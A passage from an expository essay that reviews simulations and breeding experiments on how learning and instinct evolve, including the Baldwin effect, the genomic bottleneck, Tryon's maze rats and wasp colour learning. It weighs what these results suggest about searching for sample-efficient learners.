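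### How far instinct replaces learning

Wrong genes soon disappear from the population. Learnable genes also become rarer, and as they do, replacing another one with a correct inborn gene adds less fitness. Going from ten learnable connections to five raises average fitness from 7.87 to 19.39, while making the last one inborn adds only 0.04. Hinton and Nowlan noticed that there was very little selection for fixing the last few connections, because an organism can learn them in a few trials.

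Harvey found that chance then makes some of the remaining learning permanent. The first successful organism multiplies so fast that its learnable genes spread along with its correct ones. After that, fitness differences are so small that chance can determine which version of a gene survives. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one connection had become learnable in every organism after 500 generations. Without mutation, selection then has no correct version of that gene left to favour.

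Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that the original simulation and its many repetitions showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. To test whether learned settings become inborn, they ran the simulation at least 100,000 times, each time until all 1,000 organisms were genetically identical. All 20 connections became inborn in only 16.7 per cent of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. They estimate that without learning this would happen in about one run in 10 million, so learning makes it more than a million times as likely.

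The number of learning trials in a lifetime also matters. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, points out that Hinton and Nowlan chose their numbers carefully, since 1,000 trials roughly match the 1,024 combinations that an average organism would have to try at the start. Fontanari and Santos found that the Baldwin effect is strongest with fewer trials. With 20 connections, the fully inborn solution was most common when organisms had about 250. When trials are plentiful, organisms learn the answer so easily that being born with it brings almost no advantage, but when trials are very scarce, hardly any organism succeeds and learning cannot guide the search.

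The learning that survives is still random guessing, because no gene can change the learning rule. An organism with three learnable connections learns fast only because it has eight combinations to try. When the problem never changes, selection for fast learning therefore reduces the number of combinations until there is little or nothing left to learn.

The outcome might differ if genes could improve the learning itself. Federici simulated learning individuals that could communicate, and argues that selection may favour individuals that are better at learning a behaviour over those born better at performing it. Once this begins, learned behaviour becomes much less likely to turn into instinct, even if learning carries a fitness penalty. This suggests that an outer loop should be able to change the learning rule as well as the starting knowledge.

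It can be hard to tell whether evolution has changed learning or instinct. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148 rounds of training to reach a set standard, while networks that had not evolved needed 1,597. The paper presents this as support for the Baldwin effect. But a network can reach a standard sooner because it learns better or because it starts closer to the goal, and the number of rounds doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't measure sample efficiency directly, since each round can reuse the same examples.

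### Environments that change

Genes can store the answer to Hinton and Nowlan's problem because every generation faces the same one. Suppose instead that offspring settle in different places, and that the right setting for one of the 20 connections depends on the place. If the other 19 are inborn and correct, an organism that learns the last one scores 19.96 on average wherever it lives. An organism with an inborn setting scores 20 where that setting is right and 1 where it is wrong. Learning loses only 0.04 points on average, while a wrong setting loses 19, so the learner does better on average if the inborn setting would be wrong for more than about one organism in 500.

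The right setting must also stay the same long enough for an organism to benefit from learning it. If it changed after every trial, an organism would gain nothing by finding it. Learning therefore has the greatest advantage when conditions differ from one lifetime to the next but are fairly stable within each. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) cites earlier work by Turney, who showed that the Baldwin effect, through which learning influences evolution, can speed evolution up or slow it down, depending on how stable the environment is.

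*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) tested these ideas on 1,000 simulated animals looking for food. Each animal has a small neural network that predicts how much energy a food contains from a cue such as its colour or smell. The cues lie on a circle with a circumference of 2. One cue marks the best food, and quality falls on either side of it. The position of the best food shifts by about 0.1, 0.25 or 0.4 every 1, 10 or 100 generations.

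An animal lives for 500 steps and spends the first part of its life learning. In each learning step it meets one random food, predicts its quality, finds out the true quality and adjusts four of its network's connections. The change in connection $j$ is

$$\Delta w_j = L\,(Q - Q_p)\,x_j$$

Here $Q$ is the true quality, $Q_p$ is the predicted quality, $x_j$ is the activity of the node the connection comes from, and $L$ is the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment. For the rest of its life, the animal meets five foods at each step and eats the one its network rates highest. The more energy it collects, the more offspring it has. Offspring inherit the initial connections, the learning rate and the number of learning steps, with occasional mutations, but none of what their parent learned. Since learning takes time away from eating, an animal that learns in fewer steps has an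 advantage.

Kozielska and Weissing first simulated populations that could not learn. When the best food moved by 0.4 every generation, they did no better than random choice, which obtains about 41 per cent of the energy of the best food on offer. When the best food moved by 0.1 every 100 generations, evolution could keep up. The animals then chose almost as well as learners and collected more energy than them, because they spent no time learning.

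The researchers then let the number of learning steps evolve. It settled at about 17 in environments that changed every generation and fell to zero where changes were small and rare. Where learning survived, the number of steps and the quality of the animals' choices hardly depended on how often or how far the food moved. The inborn predictions had stopped following the environment, and the animals relied entirely on learning to correct them.

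Lifespan also affected how often learning evolved. It evolved less often in animals that lived for only 50 steps, where each learning step took up 2 per cent of a lifetime. When these animals did evolve learning, they learned for fewer steps than long-lived ones but for a larger share of their lives, and they made worse choices.

A need for learning did not always cause it to evolve. Learning evolved less easily when only a narrow range of cues marked good food, even though mistakes did more harm in that case, which might be expected to strengthen selection for learning. This was probably because most of the foods an animal sampled were almost worthless, so it learned little from them about which cues marked the good ones.

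In a population of random networks, learning brings no benefit, so the learning period may shrink to zero before the networks can benefit from it. Kozielska and Weissing prevented this by fixing the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations. A breeder who selected for speed from the first generation could lose the learning period in the same way.

The evolved animals are sample-efficient, since they can work out a new environment from 17 foods, but they are also narrow. In a given simulation there is always one best food, and quality always falls off around it in the same way, so an animal only has to find out where on the circle that food is. This fits the Bayesian theory of Ortega and colleagues, which predicts that a learner becomes efficient at whatever varied while it was evolving. Learning persists if the environment changes between generations, but it becomes general only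 if those changes are very diverse.

Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, show a similar pattern. They can store an answer in their connections during training or work it out from examples in the input when they are used. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that stable tasks favour stored answers, while reliable cues in the input favour learning from examples. The tasks were deliberately simple.

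### Prepared learning

Genes can also make some things easier to learn than others, which psychologists call prepared learning. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (Lotem and Halpern, 2025) gives the example of rats, which readily associate stomach illness with a taste they encountered even hours earlier, but not with a light or a sound. This makes sense because, in nature, something the rat ate is much more likely to have caused the illness than a light or a sound.

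Prepared learning can evolve quickly. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes an experiment in which the biologists Dunlap and Stephens exposed fruit flies to an unpleasant taste paired with colours or odours, and varied how reliable each kind of signal was. After 40 generations, the flies had become more sensitive to the kind of signal that had been more reliable for their ancestors.

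*Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* (Lindström, Selbing and Olsson, 2016) calls such a bias an "evolutionary prior". The flies still have to learn which colour or odour goes with the bad taste, but they don't give both kinds of signal equal weight. They therefore need fewer samples in environments like those of their ancestors, and would probably need more in an environment where the other kind of signal mattered. The experiment changed what the flies learned most easily, which is different from breeding animals for learning speed itself.

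Newly hatched chicks also combine instinct with learning. Versace and Vallortigara report that chicks that have never seen a face prefer to approach patterns that look like one. The chicks then learn what their own mother looks like. Genes could store the general arrangement of eyes and mouth because it stayed the same over many generations, but they could not store the appearance of a particular hen, which is new to every brood.

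An animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it, so instinct keeps an advantage over learning where the same dangers recur. Lindström and colleagues simulated agents that repeatedly chose among ten options, of which up to seven were dangerous and killed half of those who chose them. The agents could learn from their own rewards, and they could evolve inborn preferences and the ability to learn from others. Inborn preferences evolved reliably, even where learning from others became the dominant strategy. In dangerous environments, these preferences helped the agents survive but made them worse at finding the largest rewards. Candidates in an artificial search can't learn from fatal mistakes either, so a search meant to encourage learning should let them survive their early mistakes.

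### Can tuning produce advanced cognition?

In the fly experiment, evolution adjusted a simple learning mechanism. Lotem and Halpern argue that similar adjustments can also account for advanced cognition, including much of the gap between people and other animals in learning sequences. In their theory, memory is a network of things the animal has encountered, with links between those that occurred together. Genes determine what the animal pays attention to, how much each experience strengthens a memory and how fast memories fade, but they don't specify what the network contains.

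In one example, each sighting of an object adds 1 unit to the weight of its memory, and the weight falls by 0.1 units a minute. If the weight reaches 4, the memory becomes permanent. An object that the animal sees every five minutes will be permanently remembered within 30 to 40 minutes, while one that it sees once an hour never will. The fading works as a rough statistical test that removes most coincidences and keeps the patterns that recur.

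The example also shows a danger in selecting for speed. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 would reduce the number of sightings needed from seven to three, an apparently large gain in sample efficiency, but the animal would also form a permanent memory of any coincidence that happened three times in ten minutes. A fitness function based on the number of sightings would favour the lower threshold unless false memories also lowered the score.

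Lotem and Halpern focus mainly on chunking, which is joining elements into a unit with its own meaning, as syllables make up a word. Twenty syllables can form 8,000 sequences of three, and most of them mean nothing. An animal that remembered every combination it met would need an enormous memory, and many combinations would mislead it. If memories fade at the right rate, the chance combinations disappear and the useful ones remain. In computer simulations, Lotem and colleagues progressed from simple associations to chains of associations and then to hierarchies of chunks. The last version reproduced a range of findings about human language.

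If this theory is right, fairly small genetic changes could turn a simple learner into a much more powerful one, and an outer loop might find general intelligence sooner than the complexity of the human brain suggests. The simulations make such a path plausible, though they can't establish that evolution took it. Lotem and Halpern say that a theory of this kind is unlikely to be quite right. They also stress that the settings have to match how often things occur in the animal's surroundings. An animal with settings tuned to one environment may memorise noise in another, or forget what matters there. So the theory supports the claim that evolution can reach advanced learning more strongly than the claim that selection for speed will favour it.

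### The genomic bottleneck

Even when the right behaviour never changes, a genome may not have room for everything that animals learn. Hinton and Nowlan gave each connection its own gene but acknowledged that real genes don't work that way. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the human genome, which holds about $10^9$ bits of information, with the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The cortex has about $10^{10}$ neurons, and a full list of its connections would take at least $10^{15}$ bits, roughly a million times what the genome holds.

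This gap is the genomic bottleneck, and simple animals don't necessarily have it. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold up to 200 million bits.

The human genome must therefore contain rules for building a brain instead of a list of connections. Short rules can specify a lot of wiring. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. But a regular grid doesn't encode a skill such as building a spider's web, so Shuvaev and colleagues investigated whether a short description could also contain the knowledge needed for a particular task.

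Researchers used a large network to perform a task and a much smaller network as its genome. The small network takes the labels of any two neurons in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They rebuilt the large network from the small one and repeated the cycle. A rebuilt network's inborn ability is its performance before any more training.

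The compressed genomes preserved much of the trained networks' ability. On handwritten digits, a network rebuilt from a genome 322 times smaller got 94 per cent right without further training, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained network. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, it still got 79 per cent right. On CIFAR-10, a harder task that involves classifying colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after full training. In a video game, performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

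Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compression would also keep what was generally useful and discard the details, but on simple problems it did not. A network built from the genome for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

The results were better on more complex problems. A network built from the photograph genome learned to read house numbers much faster than one that started from scratch. It did as well as a network that received the original connections, although the genome was 92 times smaller. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which detects basic visual features, the compressed version reached 50 per cent correct in 3.2 rounds of training, while the uncompressed one took 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting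 from scratch, probably because those layers had specialised in the original photographs.

Compression also helped a simulated cheetah learn to run. Without it, the cheetah often found odd ways of moving, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. With about fivefold compression, it ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, cheetahs with compression adapted much faster, because the others had to unlearn odd techniques that no longer worked well.

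These gains come from transfer, the use of old knowledge on a new task, and not from an improvement in the learning process itself. On the photographs, compressed networks started at a higher level and then followed the same learning curve as networks that started from scratch. A better start reduces the number of samples needed to reach a threshold, so a fitness function based on a threshold would reward it in the same way as better learning.

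The experiments also differ from evolution because Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both loops and copied the results of learning back into the genome, which animals cannot do. They argue that the net effect is similar to that of Darwinian evolution. It may be, but a search by mutation and selection might take far longer to find such compact genomes, or might not find them.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks built from repeated modules. After the first module is trained, the internal wiring of every module is fixed, as in a reservoir, a type of network in which only the output connections learn. One of the paper's two tasks was to read a stream of ones and zeros and report whether the number of ones among the last few digits was odd or even. Each time a network mastered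 the task for a given number of digits, it received another copy of the module and moved on to a larger number.

Hamidi and colleagues trained the links between modules either directly or through a small genome network. As the task got longer, the number of values to adjust grew steadily with direct training but stayed almost constant with the genome network. Random changes to the links also did less harm to networks with small modules when a genome network had generated those links. This supports the idea that a bottleneck encourages reusable structure, since the same wiring pattern worked for one module after another. But the genome network reduced the number of adjustable values, which is different from reducing the number of examples a learner needs. The researchers also trained everything by gradient descent and left evolutionary search for later work.

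### Does a small genome force animals to be general learners?

If genes can't specify a brain, one could conclude that experience must shape most of it. Khan and Venkatesan, in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, propose that the human brain expanded in response to this genomic bottleneck and became highly trainable as a result. They predict that animals whose genomes are small relative to their brains depend more on learning after birth. They synthesize existing literature and offer no new measurements to test the prediction.

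The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, a co-author of the compression experiments, draws almost the opposite conclusion. He thinks animals rely mainly on inborn structure, which evolution has encoded in compact rules, and that learning builds on that structure. He has made the same argument in the dispute over how much data AI should need. He and his co-authors also describe a simple model in which survival depends on how well an animal performs from birth. Over several dozen generations, animals with high inborn ability completely replaced those that had to learn everything. The model leaves out a good deal, and they admit that it doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

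The compression results favour Zador on the narrower question of whether a small genome leaves room for instinct. The genome network for handwritten digits had about 2,000 adjustable values, or 64,000 bits at 32 bits each, so a genome of a billion bits could hold about 15,000 skills of that size. Real genomes must also specify the rest of the body, and real instincts may need more space. Even so, a genome too small to list every connection could still encode many instincts.

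However, the highest compression in these experiments was a few thousandfold, and the human brain would need up to a millionfold. Learning is unlikely to fill the whole gap. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that learned $10^{15}$ bits of wiring from experience over thirty years would have to absorb a million useful bits every second. More likely, much of the wiring repeats the same patterns, and much of its exact detail doesn't matter. In that case, we can infer little from the size of the gap about how an animal's abilities divide between instinct and learning.

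The bottleneck, a limit on the size of the genome, could still push evolution towards more general learners because it restricts inborn knowledge, which a fitness function that counts only samples does not. Each built-in answer must compete for space with all the others and with rules that are useful for many tasks. Limiting the genome and counting samples together come close to the denominator of Chollet's formula, which is priors plus experience.

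A limit on genome size favors learning over instinct only if it is tight compared with the range of tasks. A thousand unrelated skills of 64,000 bits each would fit easily into a billion bits, and selection for speed could fill the genome with them. If the limit were a million bits, only about 15 would fit, and a candidate could do well on the rest only by finding structure that they share or by learning them during its lifetime. The designer of an artificial search can set a much stricter limit than the one animals evolved under.

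## What happened when animals were bred for fast learning?

Simulated organisms can evolve only the kinds of learning that their programmers allow. Real animals can already learn many things, so researchers who breed them for fast learning on one task can check whether other kinds of learning improve too. If the other kinds don't improve, selection may have changed only how the animals handle that task.

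### Tryon's rats

In 1927 the American psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats for their performance in a maze with 17 blind alleys. *The Genetics of Behavior* (Hall, 1951) describes the procedure. Tryon started with 142 rats of mixed ancestry and ran each through the maze 19 times. A rat's score was the total number of times it entered a blind alley over all the runs. Much like the area under a learning curve, this total favored rats that learned the route early. Tryon mated the best rats from the best litters with one another, and did the same with the worst rats from the worst litters.

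The two strains, known as maze-bright and maze-dull, diverged quickly, and their scores hardly overlapped by the seventh generation. Tryon continued selecting until the 22nd generation, according to Wahlsten (1972), but selection had almost no effect after the seventh. A separate experiment at the University of Minnesota had similar early results. Heron (1941) followed it to the 16th generation in *The Inheritance of Brightness and Dullness in Maze Learning Ability*.

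Some critics have suspected that the experimenters created the difference. In 1963 the psychologists Rosenthal and Fode told students that some rats were maze-bright and others maze-dull, although they had assigned the labels at random. The supposedly bright rats did slightly better. According to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an online overview, this effect was far smaller than the difference Tryon found. Tryon had also built a machine that delivered the rats into the maze and recorded their runs, so nobody handled them during the tests.

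The strains differed genetically, but the brights were not better learners in general. In 1949 L. V. Searle compared the strains on various other tasks and found that the brights were better at some and equal or worse at others. He attributed much of the difference to motivation and temperament. The brights worked hard for food but were less eager to escape from water, while the dulls cared less about food and were afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Hall also mentions Tryon's observation that the dulls were more upset than the brights inside the maze and less upset outside it. A calm, hungry rat may make fewer errors than a frightened one without being better at learning. Later experiments found that descendants of the dull strain were consistently better at visual discrimination, whether the rats were working for a reward or to avoid something unpleasant.

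The strains also differed in what they tried first. In an experiment that Hall describes, the psychologist Krechevsky put rats from both strains in a box where the correct path changed at random, so no rule could work. The brights mostly tried spatial rules, such as turning the same way each time, and the dulls mostly tried visual ones. Unselected rats tried both about equally. In effect, the two strains had different priors, and the brights' prior suited a maze.

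In 1946, Edward Tolman and colleagues trained 56 rats from Tryon's strains to reach food by a roundabout path. They then blocked the path and opened 18 new ones, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took this shortcut. Duvelle and Grieves (2026) report in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* that 53 per cent of those 19 were from the bright strain, so the two strains took the shortcut about equally often. They point out that a rat could solve Tryon's maze by memorising a series of turns or following the scent of earlier rats, and neither requires a mental map.

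However, Tolman's test may not measure spatial ability very well. Animals or people preferred the shortcut in only 17 per cent of the 47 experiments that Duvelle and Grieves reviewed. In a virtual version, the group of people who took the shortcut most often was no better than other groups at pointing towards the goal. Brights and dulls did equally well on the test, but this is only weak evidence about how general the brights' advantage was.

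A strain's advantage can also depend on its upbringing. Cooper and Zubek (1958) compared bright and dull rats raised in different conditions. After a normal upbringing, the bright rats made 117 errors on average and the dull rats made 164. After an impoverished upbringing, both made about 170, and after an enriched one, the dull rats learned as well as the bright ones. A breeder who raised all the rats in impoverished conditions could hardly have told from their scores which ones carried the useful genes.

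### Colour learning in wasps

*What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a more recent experiment on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Females spent one hour on either blue or yellow paper with fly pupae, which they could drill into and feed on. They then briefly visited the other colour, where there were no pupae. A day later, they chose between the two colours in a T-shaped maze. The researchers bred four lines only from females that chose the colour where they had found pupae, and four control lines from females picked at random.

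This design prevents some of the shortcuts available to Tryon's rats. Because some wasps trained on blue and others on yellow, an inborn preference for one colour could not raise the overall score. Every wasp had the same amount of training, so selection favoured those that learned most from it. Selection also favoured good memory, because the test came a day later.

Within 10 generations, the selected lines' score rose from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Since the scale combines the results for the two colours, this is a rise from about 61.5 to 67 per cent correct choices. The gain was modest, but Liefting and others found in 2018 that it extended beyond colour to other cues and to other rewards, according to Kraaijeveld, Oostra and colleagues (2018), in *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*.

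The wasps are therefore better evidence than the rats that selection on one task can improve learning more widely. But all the tasks were associative, meaning that the wasp had to link a cue with a reward. Getting better at forming such links could help a wasp learn about any cue it can perceive without helping it solve a problem that requires several steps of planning.

The wasps bred for faster learning showed no clear drawback that would explain why wasps hadn't already evolved it, given how easy it was to breed. Liefting and colleagues found no significant difference between the selected and control lines in lifespan, fat reserves, body size, eggs or number of offspring. The selected wasps' better memory after one day didn't come at the expense of later memory, since they also did better on the fourth and fifth days. Earlier work on the same lines had found no difference in brain size.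 The lifespan result is the least certain. The selected wasps' death rate was an estimated 22 per cent higher, but the data are compatible with anything from 12 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher.

The researchers also looked for hidden drawbacks of fast learning by relaxing the selection. If the drawbacks were large, fast learning should disappear quickly once selection stopped. After 22 generations without selection, the wasps still learned better than the controls, though worse than lines selected once every six or seven generations. Liefting and colleagues interpret this as a slow decline, and therefore as a sign that the drawbacks are small. But scores varied too much between generations to compare these wasps with the tenth generation, so the difference may have arisen because the lines with occasional selection kept improving.

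### Fruit flies and scarce food

The biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. They offered flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later, the flies could lay their eggs on either flavour, now without quinine. Mery and Kawecki raised the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. After about 15 generations, the flies had become markedly better at avoiding the flavour that had been bitter, and the improvement carried over to flavours not used in the selection.

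But the larvae of these better learners were worse at competing for scarce food. Liefting and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of being able to learn, which affect an animal whether or not it uses the ability. They list several others from earlier research. For example, selection for better learning shortened flies' lives in one experiment, and fast-learning bumblebees had shorter foraging careers. The wasps in their study lived in comfortable conditions and did not have to compete for food as larvae, so they might have had the same weakness as the flies without anyone noticing.

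*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (Nepoux, Babin et al., 2015) looked for such trade-offs by crossing 12 inbred lines from a wild Swiss population in all 144 combinations and testing how well the offspring learned to avoid a smell that had come with violent shaking. Between 73 and 83 per cent of flies avoided the smell, depending on the line, and the differences were largely genetic. Lines that learned well were no worse at surviving or developing on poor food, and no more vulnerable to infection. However, a weak trade-off would be hard to detect with only 12 lines. The researchers also measured how larvae coped with poor food, but not how well they competed for it.

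Costs of this kind could keep natural selection from favouring the fastest learners, even when the necessary genes are available.

### Guppies with larger brains

Breeders can also select for a physical trait that might improve learning, so they don't need to choose a learning task. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) studied guppies from three lines selected for large brains relative to body size and three selected for small ones. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size.

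The researchers put 36 males from the third generation through a maze once a day for two weeks, with a female at the end as the reward. On the first day, the large-brained and small-brained males took about equally long. Over the last three days, the large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and the small-brained males averaged 86. The groups were equally quick to leave the starting area and had swum equally fast in other tests, so the difference probably reflects learning.

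In an earlier test, guppies learned to tell two symbols from four for a food reward. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females, but brain size made no clear difference among males. Kotrschal and colleagues suspected that food was a poor reward for males, whose reproductive success depends mainly on finding females. The maze result supports this. Still, the two tasks used different rewards and each showed a benefit in one sex, so they are weak evidence for a general improvement in learning.

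The large-brained fish also had fewer offspring and smaller guts, possibly because a larger brain takes resources from reproduction and digestion. The wasps improved without any measurable brain growth, so faster learning does not always require a larger brain.

### A general factor in mice

Selection for fast learning would be more likely to produce general learners if animals that learn one thing quickly also tend to learn other things quickly. Sauce and Matzel (2013), in *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, describe an experiment that looked for this pattern in 56 genetically varied mice. The mice had to learn five different things:

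- to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant
- to stay away from a place where something unpleasant had happened
- to find their way by keeping track of their own movements
- to tell odours apart
- to find a hidden platform in a pool

Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor accounted for 38 per cent of the differences between them, and later studies with up to nine tasks had similar results. Mice with high scores also tended to do better on two tests of simple reasoning, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.44. In one test, a mouse that saw an unfamiliar object had to infer that the food was under the only other unfamiliar object.

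Sauce and Matzel compare this factor to general intelligence in people. But nobody had bred these mice for learning, and a shared factor doesn't show that selection would act on it. The factor describes how scores vary together in one population, which can happen for reasons that offspring don't inherit. For example, mice that were well fed when young may learn everything a little faster. If that were the whole explanation, breeding from the best learners would have no effect.

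Quantitative genetics has a standard formula for how much selection on task A changes performance on task B:

$$\frac{R_B}{R_A} = r_g\,\frac{h_B}{h_A}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the changes in the average scores, measured in standard deviations. The heritability of a task, $h^2$, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from genes whose effects add up, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the square roots of the two heritabilities. The genetic correlation, $r_g$, measures how far the same genes affect scores on both tasks in the same direction. If the tasks are equally heritable and $r_g$ is 0.3, then raising performance on A by one standard deviation raises performance on B by 0.3 standard deviations. If $r_g$ is zero, B doesn't change, however closely the animals' scores on the two tasks are related. The factor that Sauce and Matzel describe comes from the scores, so it doesn't give $r_g$.

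Selection on a single task may also act mainly on traits that have little to do with learning. Sauce and Matzel discuss an analysis of the pool test, which researchers usually treat as a measure of spatial memory. The tendency to swim close to the wall accounted for 49 per cent of the differences between mice, passive floating for 19 per cent, and memory for only 13 per cent. A breeder who selected the quickest mice would probably get bold, energetic swimmers, much as Tryon seems to have got rats that were hungry and at ease in his maze.

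Scoring each animal on several tasks would help breeders select for general learning ability. If a shared factor caused 30 per cent of the variation in scores on each task, and the rest came from causes specific to that task, the shared factor would account for 68 per cent of the variation in an average of five tasks and 79 per cent in an average of nine. That factor would still have to be heritable, and it might be calmness or good health rather than learning ability. None of the breeding experiments described here selected animals on a combined score from several tasks.

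Sauce and Matzel also distinguish the causes of a trait from the causes of differences in it, using scurvy as an example. People get scurvy partly because a human gene for making vitamin C is broken. But the gene is broken in everyone, so differences in diet explain who gets the disease, and its heritability is zero. Similarly, the parts of the brain's learning machinery that are the same in all mice can't contribute to a factor based on differences between them. Those parts may be the most important for general learning, but selection can't improve them until mutations make them vary between mice.

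Breeding experiments with mice provide little evidence that selection on one task improves learning in general. Perepelkina and Poletaeva (2022), in *Selection of Mice for Object Permanence Cognitive Task Solution*, cite strains that other researchers bred for how readily they learned to fear a signal. The strains did not differ in the pool test, which suggests selection had not changed the general factor.

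Their own experiment ran for five generations. They put mice in a brightly lit box with a passage to a dark compartment, and blocked the passage with a plug that a mouse could remove with its teeth or paws. They bred one strain from mice that opened the passage quickly and another from mice that failed to open it within four minutes. By the fifth generation, a larger proportion of the first strain solved the problem.

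Mice from the successful strain may have been less anxious or more persistent, rather than better at understanding the problem. Even the mice that failed usually tried to move the plug, so they seem to have known that the passage was there. The successful strain ate more of an unfamiliar food in an unfamiliar place, and from the first generation they went through the passage faster when nothing blocked it. Perepelkina and Poletaeva warn that the gain might not last, because an earlier strain they bred to work out where a moving piece of food had gone lost its advantage in later generations.

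### What a few dozen generations can show

In most of these experiments, selection changed behaviour within 15 generations. Such rapid change usually comes from genetic variants already present in the population. Kraaijeveld and colleagues found 118 places in the wasps' DNA, in or near 128 genes, where the selected lines consistently differed from the controls. Many of those genes probably don't affect learning and changed only because they sit close to genes that do. A separate set of 34 genes had become much more or less active. Learning in these wasps therefore seems to depend on many genes, and selection made the useful variants of some of them more common.

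This kind of change can be fast, but it slows as the useful variants run out. That may be why Tryon's rats stopped diverging after the seventh generation, though maze scores also can't improve past zero errors. Further progress would depend on new mutations, which are rare in populations of a few hundred animals. The speed of change in the first ten generations is therefore weak evidence of how far selection could go in a thousand.

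The animals also began with brains that could already learn, remember and find their way around. Lotem and Halpern propose that evolution can reach advanced cognition by adjusting a simple learning mechanism. The experiments show that selection can adjust learning quickly, but not that such adjustments add up to a new kind of ability. The follow-up tests used tasks that unselected members of the species could already learn to some extent, so they could detect faster learning but were not designed to detect an ability that the ancestors lacked entirely.

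A stronger test would select animals on a wide and changing set of tasks, and regularly check them on kinds of task that had never affected which animals bred. It would also have to run much longer. Tryon needed eleven years for his first 18 generations, and at that rate 1,000 generations of rats would take about 600 years. The same number of generations would take almost 40 years in *Nasonia* wasps, which develop from egg to adult in about two weeks.

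## Did selection for efficient learning produce human intelligence?

Breeding rats for 600 years is impractical, but natural selection acted on human ancestors for far longer. Their brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years, and humans are the only species known to have evolved human-level intelligence. If selection for sample efficiency produced that intelligence, the human case is strong evidence that such selection can lead to general intelligence.

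However, natural selection rewarded fast learning only indirectly, and large brains had major drawbacks. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two of them: the female pelvis changed in disadvantageous ways to make room for large-headed babies, and human babies are born prematurely by the standards of other primates. The benefits of larger brains must have outweighed these drawbacks, but researchers disagree about what the benefits were.

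### General intelligence in other animals

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, ask why evolution would produce general intelligence. A specialised ability, such as food-storing birds' memory for their hiding places, needs little brain tissue and helps the animal directly, whereas a general ability needs much more tissue and helps only once the animal has used it to learn something useful. The animal may never meet the situation it could have learned from. It also has to work out, often quickly, which of the countless things around it to attend to and which of many possible responses to try.

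Burkart and colleagues nevertheless conclude that general intelligence is probably not unique to people. Their evidence comes from the factor that links different learning scores in mice and from comparisons between species. Primate species that do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others, and the species with the highest overall scores also tend to have larger brains, more self-control and more recorded innovations. They argue that separate specialised abilities would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because each species would have evolved whichever abilities its way of life required.

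Other researchers disagreed in commentaries published with the review. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, so it can't show how any mental process evolved. In another commentary, Federica Amici, Josep Call and Filippo Aureli favour a small number of broad abilities instead, noting that several studies of mammals found no single factor.

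Even if the factor is real, it isn't the same as sample efficiency. These comparisons mostly measure what animals can do, or how often observers have seen them do it, rather than how many trials they needed to learn it. A species may score well because it remembers more or resists tempting wrong answers. A rise in general intelligence during primate evolution therefore wouldn't by itself show that selection had favoured learning from little data.

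### Variable climates and clever rivals

One explanation for large brains is that they help animals cope with unpredictable surroundings by inventing new behaviour. This fits the simulations in which learning evolved when conditions changed between generations, as well as comparisons between species. Burkart and colleagues report that larger-brained birds innovate more and are more likely to establish themselves in new places, and that monkeys and apes use their intelligence to cope with seasonal changes.

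But if large brains are so useful, it is unclear why most species don't have them. Almost any animal would benefit from a better memory for where it has already looked for food. Many other species lived through the same changes in the African climate as our ancestors without evolving anything like human intelligence. An unpredictable climate may have made learning more useful, but it doesn't explain why our ancestors in particular could support the large brains it requires.

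Another explanation, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, is that intelligence evolved through competition with other members of the group. Unlike the weather, rivals evolve too. If outwitting rivals brings food or mates, each gain in cleverness makes outwitting them harder for everyone else, so brains can keep growing even if the surroundings stay the same.

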